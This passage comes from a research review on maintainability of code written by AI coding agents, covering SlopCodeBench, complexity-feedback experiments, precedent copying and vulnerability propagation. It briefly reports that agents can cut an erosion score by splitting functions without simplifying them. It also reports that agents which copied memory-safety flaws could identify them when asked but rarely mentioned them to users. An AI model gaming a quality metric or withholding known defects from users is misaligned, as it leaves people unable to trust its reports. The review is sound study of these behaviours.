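Doernenburg calls his article an anecdote, though he thinks the faults fall into patterns. Accounts like his and Hansson's show what design failures look like and how developers noticed them, but they can't show how common the failures are. Developers tend to write about episodes that surprised them, and rarely about pull requests that were fine. They also can't report faults that no one has found yet.

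Some experienced developers report little trouble. In *Look at all the things he's not doing*, a critical response to Hansson's keynote, Croll (2026) mentions that on the previous day he had upgraded an old Rails application, added a couple of features, and shipped and reviewed 21 bug fixes for CoverageBook, the product he works on. He now decides how much of the code to review depending on whether he can check the result in another way. He agrees with Hansson about where programming is going but complains that the keynote did not explain how to get there. When Hansson asked the audience of 1,200 who still wrote a substantial amount of code by hand, about five people raised their hands.

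Bug fixes suit agents well, as SWE-sweep's results with bug reports showed. The fix usually belongs in code that already exists, so the agent has less opportunity to invent a second way of doing something. A day of bug fixes is impressive, but it's a different job from adding 20 features to a product.

Ernesto Tagwerker worries about a slower kind of failure, in which the code may be well designed but nobody understands it. His company, FastRuby.io, has spent more than 60,000 hours upgrading Rails applications, much of it on understanding code that nobody on the current team remembers writing. 37signals is rewriting the server behind its email service, HEY, in the programming language Rust, and Hansson treats that code as a black box, judging it by what it does. Tagwerker (2026), in *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails*, calls this a big bet for a team without 37signals' resources. He wants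 someone who understands the system to be there when something breaks in production. He argues that companies will produce forgotten code faster if nobody reads what agents write.

Tagwerker works on old code for a living, and people wrote nearly all of it, so the 60,000 hours are evidence of human forgetfulness. Agents may even be better at explaining such code than the people who inherit it. Hansson told On Rails that GPT-5.5 had explained intricate parts of Basecamp's keyboard handling to him, including why each awkward line was necessary. However, he had already read the code and knew when to be suspicious of the answer.

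## SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

Hansson and Doernenburg judged agents' work by reading it, in products that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures code as it grows, without a human design to start from. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. An agent starts in an empty folder and writes a program that meets the first specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and has to extend its own program.

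The specifications cover only the commands that a user types (or the requests that another program sends) and the output that comes back. The agent decides how to divide the program into files and functions. It never sees the tests, because a test that called a function by name would give away part of the design. It also starts each checkpoint in a fresh session, so it can learn about its earlier decisions only from the code. Ma and colleagues' reuse experiment worked in a similar way, but it began with established Python libraries, whereas here the agent wrote all the existing code itself.

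An agent strictly solves a checkpoint only if its program passes all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can make it fail the later checkpoints too. The benchmark also has an isolated score, which ignores the older tests, and a core score, which covers only behaviour that the specification mentions or shows.

### A search tool in five steps

In one problem, `code_search`, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code.

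| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text and regular expressions (text patterns) in Python files |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Find code by its structure, using placeholders |
| 4 | Add selector rules and replace matches automatically |
| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files |

At checkpoint 1, the quickest program looks for files ending in `.py` and writes "python" into every result. That is correct. At checkpoint 2 the agent can add conditions wherever the code mentions Python, or it can put everything that depends on the language in one place:

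```python
EXTENSIONS = {
    "python": [".py"],
    "javascript": [".js", ".mjs", ".cjs"],
    "cpp": [".cc", ".cpp", ".cxx", ".hh", ".hpp", ".hxx"],
}
```

Both versions pass the tests, but at checkpoint 5 an agent with the table has to add three rows, while an agent with scattered conditions has to find and extend each condition.

Checkpoint 3 is harder. For a rule such as `print($X)`, the tool must find every call to `print` and include in its output the text that stands in the place of `$X`. In `print(max(a, b))`, that text is `max(a, b)`. A text search can't reliably match opening and closing brackets, so the tool has to parse the code into a tree of its parts.

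*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, by the benchmark's lead author, Gabriel Orlanski, examines how several older models handled this step. Orlanski says he would write a short loop that passes the text to each rule and collects the results, so that a new kind of rule needs no change to the loop. GPT-5.2-Codex instead extended its search function to more than 140 lines. The function goes through all the rules once for exact text and regular expressions, then goes through the structural rules separately, and builds the result record in four places. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made its existing function skip structural rules and handled them in the main program. Orlanski counts four places there that would need updating if the output format changed.

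Claude Opus 4.5 did better. It added one branch to the existing function and put the tree matching in its own class. But the class returns records without the rule's identifier, so the calling code copies four fields into a new record just to add the identifier.

At checkpoint 4 the tool must also rewrite the code it finds and handle conflicting replacements. An agent whose code builds result records in one place could add the replacement there, but an agent whose code builds them in four places would have to change all four. One solution shown by Orlanski and colleagues had a 117-line function by checkpoint 5, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

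### The two measures

Structural erosion measures this pile-up of logic in a few functions. Each function has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its number of lines:

```text
mass = CC × √lines

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions
```

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Suppose a small program has three functions:

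| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the files | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Read the rules | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Print the results | 6 | 100 | 6 × 10 = 60 |

Only the search function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120 / 200 = 0.60. If the agent handles the next request by adding four branches and 44 lines to that function, the function's mass becomes 16 × 12 = 192, the total becomes 272, and erosion rises to about 0.71.

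Only functions with complexity above 10 contribute to erosion, so an agent can lower the score by splitting a function without removing any branches. The original search function has 11 branches. If the agent moves six of them into a helper function, the two functions have complexities of 6 and 7, and erosion drops from 0.60 to zero.

Verbosity is the share of lines that match a known wasteful pattern or duplicate the structure of other code. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 patterns for ast-grep, a structural search tool. A typical pattern flags a variable that the program uses only once. A line that meets both conditions counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10) / 200 = 0.40.

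### Growth over the checkpoints

SlopCodeBench tested fifteen models, and none solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. Scores were much higher on the core tests, with a best of 67.3%. The paper's text attributes this score to Claude Opus 4.5, but its table lists 57.7% for Opus 4.5 and 67.3% for Opus 4.6.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 functions with a complexity of 10 or more and ended with 23.7. Opus 4.7's first version of `forge`, a tool for managing resources, used a standard Python library to read command-line options. Its `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, for example one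 for `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`. The function then had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which made its mass about 18 times as large as in the first version.

Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from copying. Structural duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. So agents wrote wasteful code at a steady rate from the start, while duplicates accumulated. Orlanski traces one case through `circuit_eval`, a digital circuit simulator. At checkpoint 3, Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read values made of zeros and ones. Checkpoint 4 added a third value, X, and the agent wrote a nearly identical 75-line function that also accepts it. It also copied the class that evaluates a circuit. Both reading functions were still there, unchanged, four checkpoints and more than 4,500 lines later.

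The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The agents' own messy code may be to blame, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and a bigger program takes longer to read even if it is tidy. To separate these causes, someone would have to give an agent the same late checkpoint on top of a well-designed program. Orlanski and colleagues never swapped in a reference solution, because that would cut the link between an agent's early decisions and their later effects.

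### Against 473 human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 randomly chosen commits each.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents, all checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human growth per sampled commit | 0.0022 | 0.0053 |
| Agent growth per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0264 |

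Only 18 of the 473 repositories are more verbose than the average agent program. One of them is Hugging Face's `transformers`, a popular library of AI models. Its verbosity is 0.451 because it has a separate implementation for each family of models, so a high score doesn't always mean careless work.

The difference in growth is harder to interpret. An agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature to a program that is a few hours old, but the gap between two sampled commits may be a day or several years. Shares also change more easily in a small program, where one bad function can dominate. Human code got worse too. Verbosity rose in 256 of the 378 repositories with enough history (68%), not far below the agents' 75.5%. Erosion rose in 53%, but that figure covers only 196 repositories.

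No human programmers worked on the 36 problems. The prompt told the agents to write a program that fully solves the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." A human programmer given those instructions might also write messy code.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with three OpenAI models. The first, "anti-slop", told the agent to group related functions into files and to avoid giant functions, single-use variables, heavy nesting and needless checks. The second told it to plan before coding, write a simple solution, and then refactor.

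Both helped from the beginning. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The paper reports three different figures for the largest cut in erosion: a third in the abstract, 57.6% in the detailed results and 62.3% in the summary of findings. The values in its table work out to about 57%.

After that better start, the code still declined at about the same rate, an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to end. The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. GPT-5.5 strictly solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and 29 without it, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same number either way. Each combination was run once, so some of the difference for GPT-5.5 may be chance.

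The anti-slop prompt names several things that the two measures count, so lower scores are unsurprising. The lower scores show that agents can follow such instructions, but not that the next feature became easier to add.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, listed 34 runs in November. These are some of them:

| Model | Effort setting | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
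|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.754 | 0.363 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.789 | 0.391 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |
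| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.760 | 0.481 | $2.17 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, 16.3%, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Verbosity has fallen much more sharply than strict scores have risen, and Astra's 0.158 is half of GPT-5.5's figure. Erosion shows no such trend. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion on the leaderboard, and a run by the older GPT-5.4 has the lowest, 0.280. That run's figures match the paper's anti-slop run, although the leaderboard doesn't label it as such.

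In all three pairs, the run at higher effort, which lets a model reason for longer, had lower erosion. The gap was large for Opus 5.5, and both of its runs used the same version of Claude Code. Its higher-effort run cost four times as much, and the agent strictly solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

Scores can only be compared safely within one copy of the leaderboard. In a June copy of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, what appears to be the same GPT-5.5 run had a verbosity of 0.269 instead of 0.319, and a strict score of 14.3% instead of 14.8%. The list of wasteful patterns has also grown, from 137 in the paper to 341 in November, or 205 without repeats. Astra's 0.158 may therefore not be better than the human average of 0.19, which comes from the older rules. The November page also lists the share of GPT-5.5's lines that match a wasteful pattern as 0.890. By the page's own definition, verbosity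 can't be lower than that share, so something in the column is wrong or mislabelled.

### Complexity reports during the run

A prompt at the start of each checkpoint didn't stop the decline. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), a program measured the functions an agent had changed after each edit and added a short report to the agent's next prompt. The report listed every changed function with a complexity above 6 and included an instruction to bring it under that limit. In one example, the function `attrib` had a complexity of 18.

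Frequent reminders might change an agent's behaviour even without measurements, so a control group received the same general advice at the same moments but no figures. This advice included simplifying nested conditions and extracting helpers with clear names. Other groups received no messages, a report on lines that the agent's own tests didn't run, or both reports. Four models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each worked through 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems twice in every group.

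With the advice alone, final erosion was 0.430 for DeepSeek, 0.530 for GLM and 0.696 for Luna. Adding complexity reports lowered these to about 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004. The reports had little left to reduce for Haiku, because the advice alone had already cut its erosion by 0.383, to 0.046. With the reports, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models, even though each checkpoint began in a fresh session. The reports therefore stopped the rise in erosion, which the prompts in the earlier study had not done.

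Much of the drop came from splitting functions, as in the worked example. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with a single caller were written inside that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. That check is rather harsh, since breaking a long function into well-named parts does make it easier to read. The researchers looked at 20 of the largest reductions and judged that in 17 of them the code had been divided into named, testable concepts. Total branches also fell by 14% to 21% for these three models, so some of the code did become simpler.

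Agents given complexity reports wrote programs that passed about as many hidden tests as those written with the advice alone. The pooled difference was +0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +1.8. When agents received both reports, the estimate was −1.7, and the researchers can't rule out a small loss. The more convincing of their two explanations is that the programs are tiny compared with commercial software and a run ends after at most eight checkpoints, so tidy code has little time to help. They also suggest that pass rates on SlopCodeBench are close to their ceiling, but with the advice alone the models passed only 67% to 78% of the final tests.

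Test reports alone raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by an average of 0.057, so a team that gives its agents one number to improve may make another worse. Complexity reports helped old codebases much less. When agents updated published projects to their next release, erosion fell by less than 0.004 from about 0.33. The reports cover only the functions that an agent changes, and most of the code in those projects predates the agent's work.

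### Ten applications built with Cursor

The SlopCodeBench problems are mostly command-line tools and small web services. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, studied larger applications with screens, servers and databases. One of the researchers built ten of them with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and wrote none of the code by hand. The ten include an online shop, a blog and a social network.

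The researchers' early attempts, made with little planning, produced programs that failed to run or had serious logical errors once they grew. For the final ten applications, the researcher first had Cursor write lists of requirements and features, then built and tested one feature at a time. The applications averaged 16,965 lines in 114 files. Two of the researchers then checked every requirement by hand, and the applications met 91% of them on average.

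They also ran two static analysis tools. One of them, CodeScene, reported 1,305 design issues, including 383 cases of duplicated code and 377 overly complex methods (functions that belong to a class). In an app for learning Chinese vocabulary, six methods generate quizzes and their answer options at three levels of difficulty. Together they contain about 150 duplicated lines and 30 unique ones, so a fix to the shared logic has to be made in three places. In a program for writing CVs, one 1,693-line file handles PDF requests and also contains the page designs, as text inside functions.

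The second tool, SonarQube, reported 4,805 issues, but the researchers threw out 1,612 as false alarms. Of the 3,193 that remained, 540 came from a single rule about declaring the inputs of components in React, a library for building web pages. Only 133 issues turned up in both tools. Totals like these depend heavily on the choice of tool and rules. Nobody built the same ten applications by hand, so the study can't show whether Cursor's code has more problems than a human team's would. The individual examples are more useful because a developer can see how much work each one would take to change.

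Kashif and colleagues warn that such tools work better on single files than on the architecture of a whole system, and may miss unclear boundaries between modules.

### What the scores leave out

SlopCodeBench's erosion and verbosity scores would barely reflect the web shop's five different checks for whether an order had left the warehouse. Each check is only a line or two and they share hardly any text, so both scores could be close to zero.

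Erosion can also penalise reasonable code. A function that chooses a search routine by rule type gains a branch with every new type. Once it has ten branches, its whole mass counts as eroded, although a reader can still follow it easily. Orlanski himself says that `if` statements would be acceptable in `code_search`, which is unlikely to need more than five kinds of rule.

Agents can also spread code over many small files without a sensible division between them. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take on roles such as architect and engineer, to build five applications from four increasingly detailed requests each. The requests called for modular code, because in early trials the agents had tended to put everything in one script or one huge class. The agents then created separate files but often scattered related behaviour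 among them, a problem the paper calls a "modular mirage".

Their evidence is limited to 20 programs, one fairly old model and one automatic detector. They also report a correlation of 0.94 between a program's length and its number of architectural smells, and conclude that agents lose control of the design as the code grows. But they count smells per program, and a program with ten times as many lines can contain more smells even if its quality is the same. The mirage is still a plausible failure, and SlopCodeBench's measures could score it well, since scattered code can consist of short, simple functions that don't repeat each other.

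Erosion is also a poor predictor of whether an agent passes the next checkpoint (the correlation is −0.018). Orlanski and colleagues list the design decisions that each problem is meant to test. One of those for `code_search` is where to draw the boundary between programming languages, but no score measures whether an agent drew it well. Judging that requires reading the code, as Orlanski did for a handful of solutions.

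## An experiment on what agents copy from existing code

In SlopCodeBench, agents build on their own code, so the benchmark can't show how much existing code influences what they write next. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the request the same and varied the surrounding code across 5,625 runs with four coding agents. It tested small decisions where both options are correct, such as whether a web service sends a task's ID as a number or as text.

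### Six endpoints and a seventh

Their test program is a small web service for managing tasks. It uses Flask, a Python framework for building web services. Other programs talk to it through endpoints, each of which answers one kind of request. Three endpoints create, update and list tasks, and three do the same for projects. Each has its own file. The agent had to add a seventh endpoint that returns a single task. The reply is in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, and the ID can take either of two forms:

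```python
{"id": task.id}         # sends {"id": 7}
{"id": str(task.id)}    # sends {"id": "7"}
```

A service with very long IDs is safer sending them as strings, because JavaScript can't store every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly. But a reader can't tell from `str(task.id)` whether the programmer converted the ID for this reason.

The experiment covered six such decisions:

| Decision | What agents wrote without examples | The other option |
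|---|---|---|
| Task ID | A number | A string |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a yes/no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the reply | The task's data alone | The same data inside a `data` field |
| Task not found | Return the error on the spot | Raise an error for a central handler |
| Text label for a priority | Look it up in a table | A chain of `if` and `elif` |

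The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Each agent ran 15 times in each of its set-ups, always on a fresh copy of the repository. Hidden tests accepted both options, and a separate program recorded which one the agent used.

### Defaults

The researchers first deleted all six endpoints and left only the database and the application skeleton. For each decision, all four agents preferred the same option, and they chose it in 359 of 360 runs. The exception was one Sonnet run that didn't use a lookup table. These defaults are the most direct way to do each thing. The agents sent the ID as the database stores it, picked the shorter name and added no wrapper around the data.

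The researchers then put the endpoints back, with all six rewritten to use the opposite of the agents' default. The agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. For the priority labels, they had used a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of 60 when every endpoint had a chain of conditions.

The request in this stage told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any. So the near-perfect score partly measures how well agents obey that instruction. The instruction is realistic, though, since one of the rules that users wrote for their agents in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) puts the patterns of the surrounding code ahead of general style guides.

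### Files about the same thing

Real codebases rarely follow one convention throughout, so Zhu and colleagues also tested mixed conventions. For each decision, they chose one option in advance as the alternative. This was the option that agents don't choose by themselves, except for the priority labels, where it was the lookup table. They put the alternative into one, two or three of the task files while the project files used the other option, and vice versa. Because the new endpoint returns a task, the task files are its local precedents, and the project files belong to what the paper calls a sibling resource.

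| Files that use the alternative | In the task files | In the project files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One of three | 21% | 0% |
| Two of three | 49% | 0% |
| Three of three | 96% | 4% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent also used the alternative. Agents did so in 347 of 360 runs when there were three local examples of it, and in 13 when the three examples were in the project files. The 13 runs in which agents didn't follow the local examples all came from the two Claude models, which often left out the `data` wrapper. When the project files had the wrapper as well, both models included it every time. So examples elsewhere can reinforce a local pattern, but they hardly ever override one.

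In all 45 Sonnet runs where some project files used string IDs and the task files used numbers, the agent had the project files in its context but followed the task files. It discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs. The failure in the web shop was different, because the invoice module never entered the prompt.

It also mattered which local file held the example. With GPT-6 Sol, the researchers put string IDs in two of the three task files. None of 15 runs used strings when these were the files for creating and updating tasks, but all 15 did when they were the files for updating and listing tasks. For field names, Sonnet followed a single example in the list file in 11 of 15 runs, but followed two examples in the other files in none. The researchers detected no such effect with IDs in Opus 4.8.

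Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file has so much influence. One likely reason is that listing is the only existing task endpoint that reads tasks without changing them, so it is the most similar to the new endpoint. If so, agents follow the most similar code regardless of how often each pattern occurs.

A team that has converted two of three files from an old convention to a new one can expect new code to follow the new convention only about half the time, though this varies with the decision and with which files were converted first. For the yes/no field names, only one run in 60 followed the new convention when two of the three files had been converted, but every run did once the third was converted.

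### A written rule against six examples

The next stage tested whether a person can overrule the existing code. All six existing endpoints used one option, and the researchers wanted the other. They tested two of the decisions, IDs and the `data` wrapper, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. The request contained a written rule, a code example, both or neither. The rule for IDs was an instruction to send them as strings in the new endpoint, with a statement that this took precedence over what existing endpoints did. The example was only a snippet such as `"id": str(task.id)`. A run succeeded if the code passed the tests and used the option the researchers wanted.

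| In the request | Sonnet, IDs | Sonnet, wrapper | GPT-6 Sol, IDs | GPT-6 Sol, wrapper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Example | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Rule | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 of 60 |

GPT-6 Sol treated the example as an instruction. Sonnet ignored it every time for IDs, even though a single existing file with string IDs had led it to use strings in 10 of 15 earlier runs. The researchers think models treat an example as one more precedent alongside the code in the repository, while a stated priority determines which convention they follow. The experiment can't show whether the rule would work without a stated priority, because the two always appeared together. A plain "use strings" might have worked just as well, or the models might have followed the six endpoints instead.

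In a separate set of 180 runs, the researchers moved the rule from the request to the project's instruction file. The rule worked in 60 of 60 runs in each location.

That result is about as good as possible, but it comes from one rule in a tiny repository. OpenAI's team had the opposite experience with the many rules in its large AGENTS.md. A rule that agents reliably follow over the existing code also becomes a liability once it is out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines this problem.

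### Four open-source projects

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source web services, written in Python, Go and TypeScript, to check that the results weren't specific to one toy program. They rewrote the existing endpoints to use one pattern or the other, then asked for a new endpoint. Judging by their names, at least two of the services are example projects rather than products.

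The result for errors was equally clear. In all 945 runs where the new code passed the tests and used a recognisable pattern, that pattern matched the local files. Changing the sibling resource's files had no effect.

The results for the wrapper were less clear-cut. When the local endpoints sent plain data, all 207 working solutions did too, but agents do that anyway. When the local endpoints used a wrapper, 148 of 210 solutions (70%) also used it. The paper combines these into 85%, which slightly overstates the effect of precedent. GPT-6 Sol usually copied the wrapper in every project. Sonnet always copied it in two of the projects, never in 30 runs on the Go project, and in 9 of 30 runs on one of the Python projects.

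An instruction file also worked here. Without a rule, agents followed the plain local endpoints in all 120 runs, but when the file included one, they added the wrapper and passed the tests in 117 of 120 runs.

### When the precedent is bad

None of this measures maintainability, as Zhu and colleagues themselves point out. Numbers and strings are equally good IDs. But one of the six decisions comes close to a question of quality. Here is roughly what the two versions of a priority label look like, with invented details:

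```python
# Without examples, agents wrote this
label = LABELS[priority]

# With a chain in every endpoint, they wrote this
if priority == 1:
    label = "low"
elif priority == 2:
    label = "medium"
elif priority == 3:
    label = "high"
else:
    label = "urgent"
```

The lookup adds nothing to a function's cyclomatic complexity, while the chain adds three and grows with every new priority. All four agents preferred the lookup when they had no neighbouring code to follow, but they gave it up in all 60 runs because the neighbouring code used a chain. An agent can't tell from a chain like this whether somebody needed it for a requirement that has since disappeared or just happened to write it that way.

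A bad precedent can do more harm than this. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which one option was plainly worse. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a function had once had a memory error, which lets a program read or write outside the memory reserved for its data. They removed the function's code and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or didn't. The researchers then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error.

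GPT-5.6 Sol produced a version that built and survived the test in 91% of its attempts when the nearby code was safe, but in only 42% when it was unsafe. Across five agents, the drop averaged 35 percentage points, and the smallest was 25. The agents copied without being told to follow the existing style. When the researchers did tell them to, the drops grew to between 39 and 55 points.

The agents could often recognize their own errors, which complicates the claim that agents can't tell good precedents from bad. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the specific error in about 70% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited a similar, equally unsafe piece of code in about 77% of cases. An agent's account of its own reasons may not be accurate, but it fits the outcome here.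 In their final messages to the user, however, the agents rarely mentioned a possible problem, and three of the five models never did. A review at the end of the task would probably have helped.

Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or to follow good security practice, reduced the gap, but 11 to 32 points remained. In a second experiment, agents built new web applications beside finished ones. Telling them to be careful made them warier of all the finished applications, so they copied less even from good ones than when told to follow the existing style.

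Memory errors are unusual because a test input can expose them and an expert would agree that they are wrong. Most poor conventions are more like the web shop's item-by-item rebate, which is correct until somebody changes the discount. Review prompts are unlikely to flag it. If agents treat larger patterns the way they treat IDs, an agent that adds refunds to the invoice module will also calculate the rebate item by item, even after reading the basket page. Such local inconsistencies would then persist, because agents would follow the code they are editing even when the sibling files are right.

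Each copy probably also strengthens the pattern. An agent that adds a seventh endpoint with a numeric ID leaves four local examples for the next agent instead of three, and in the experiment copying never decreased as local examples increased. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues gave each agent one task in a fresh repository, so copies could not accumulate. Sun and colleagues expect the same cycle for vulnerabilities but also studied only a single step. The closest evidence is that their agents copied more when they saw five neighbouring applications instead of one. OpenAI's team reported this kind of drift, but without a comparison.

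Reviewers could break the cycle, but they may not notice it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that they reacted neutrally or positively to agents' pull requests that duplicated existing logic with different code. Following existing patterns also doesn't ensure that an agent reuses code. Ma and colleagues saw agents rewrite existing functions, and an agent can do this in perfect local style.

Agents copy good code just as readily as bad code. Safe neighbouring code raised the share of secure web applications by an average of 4.4 percentage points compared with no neighbouring code, and unsafe code lowered it by 3.4. A team with a tidy codebase therefore gets somewhat tidier code from agents without extra work.

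### Programmers do it too

Programmers call this idea the broken windows theory, after the theory in criminology that visible neglect, such as an unrepaired window, invites more neglect. Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) tested it on 29 developers in *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*. Each developer had to extend two small Java systems, adding a new type of room to a booking system and a new type of commuter ticket to the other system. One of the two systems was clean. In the other, the researchers had made the variable names vague and duplicated logic wherever they could.

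The researchers estimated that developers with ten years' experience were about twice as likely to duplicate logic in the messy system as in the cleaner one, and more than five times as likely to give a new variable a name that didn't describe it. They could have avoided both, since the tasks had clean solutions in either version. Experience made little difference to either habit. The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' acquaintances, and included 17 people with less than five years of professional work, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

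Some of the developers gave a sensible reason for imitating bad names. If something already has a bad name in the neighbouring class, using a better one makes the code less uniform and possibly more confusing. An agent that keeps numeric IDs because the other task endpoints use them also puts consistency ahead of a better design.

But the developers also introduced more than twice as many other problems, which SonarQube detected and the researchers hadn't planted, so imitation can't explain them. In interviews, several participants described losing interest. One hardly had the will to finish and just made sure that the tests passed. Others started cleaning up instead, and one went on what he called a "refactoring spree".

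Agents seem to differ from people here. In the web application experiment, Sun and colleagues also gave agents neighbouring code full of vulnerabilities that couldn't occur in the new application. This had a small and inconsistent effect on the new code. The agents copied particular flaws where they fitted, but flawed surroundings didn't make them careless in general. The two experiments measured different things, so this isn't a direct comparison. If the difference holds, a team that uses agents should worry most about the code around the next feature, and less about an ugly module elsewhere.

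A much larger study of human code is less conclusive. In *Broken Windows*, Spinellis, Louridas and colleagues (2024) examined more than two million commits in 122 open-source projects at least ten years old. In about 40% of the C files that changed often, measures of style and structure still correlated strongly with their values ten commits earlier. This is to be expected, since most of a file stays the same from one commit to the next.

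Many developers wrote code differently in different files. The comments they added, the length of the names they chose and their use of `goto` (a jump that many style guides discourage) differed between files at opposite ends of the project's range. The researchers found no significant difference for code smells in Java. They make no claim about cause, and there are explanations other than the influence of existing code. For example, a file that accesses hardware directly may need both terse names and unusual jumps, whoever edits it.

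### Habits from training

When a repository has no relevant example, an agent relies on what it learned in training. This is true of the first file in every new project, and the agent can then copy a bad habit from that file into the second.

*Clean Code, Better Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that poor training code leads to poor output. The researchers ran SonarQube on 450,000 Python functions from open-source projects, a collection that several models had trained on, and found about 203,000 code smells. Two thirds were naming violations, such as a function called `Eq` where the rule requires lower-case letters. A language model rewrote the functions that had smells and removed 91.6% of the smells. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of each of three small open models, one on the original collection and one on the cleaned collection.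 Each version wrote 1,000 functions from the same descriptions.

| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After the original code | After the cleaned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Only the training code differed between the last two columns, so it must have caused the difference. Most of the improvement is in naming, which is the least serious kind of smell here. Without the naming breaches, the totals still fall, from 75 to 23, from 43 to 18 and from 55 to 11. The outputs were single functions, so the experiment couldn't measure duplication between files or a system's architecture.

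Other studies with weaker designs had similar results. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Siddiq and colleagues with ten small models, in which the most common smells in the training data were also the most common in the output. Nobody tested that relationship statistically. Paul and colleagues also compared Java code from four older models with reference solutions from textbooks and professional programmers. The models' code had 63% more smells on average, and it was worst on the kinds of task where human code was also worst. The models may share this pattern because they learn from human code, or because some tasks are hard to solve neatly.

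*How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) found two open models prone to 10 of 13 types of code smell and attributed this to uncurated training code, but did not test that explanation. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven older models complete code in places where bugs had occurred before, and found that 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. The models may have memorised those bugs, or they may have independently made the same mistakes as the original programmers.

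All of these models are old or small by 2026 standards. The four agents in the precedent experiment had decent defaults, including the lookup table, so they picked up the poor habit from the repository.

Training can also outweigh the code a model is given. Paul and colleagues cite work by Feischl and Kern, who had models translate programs from one language into another. The translations had code smells that resembled what the models had learned for the new language, and the smells in the original programs didn't carry over.

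## VS Code's layering rule and other tests of written architecture rules

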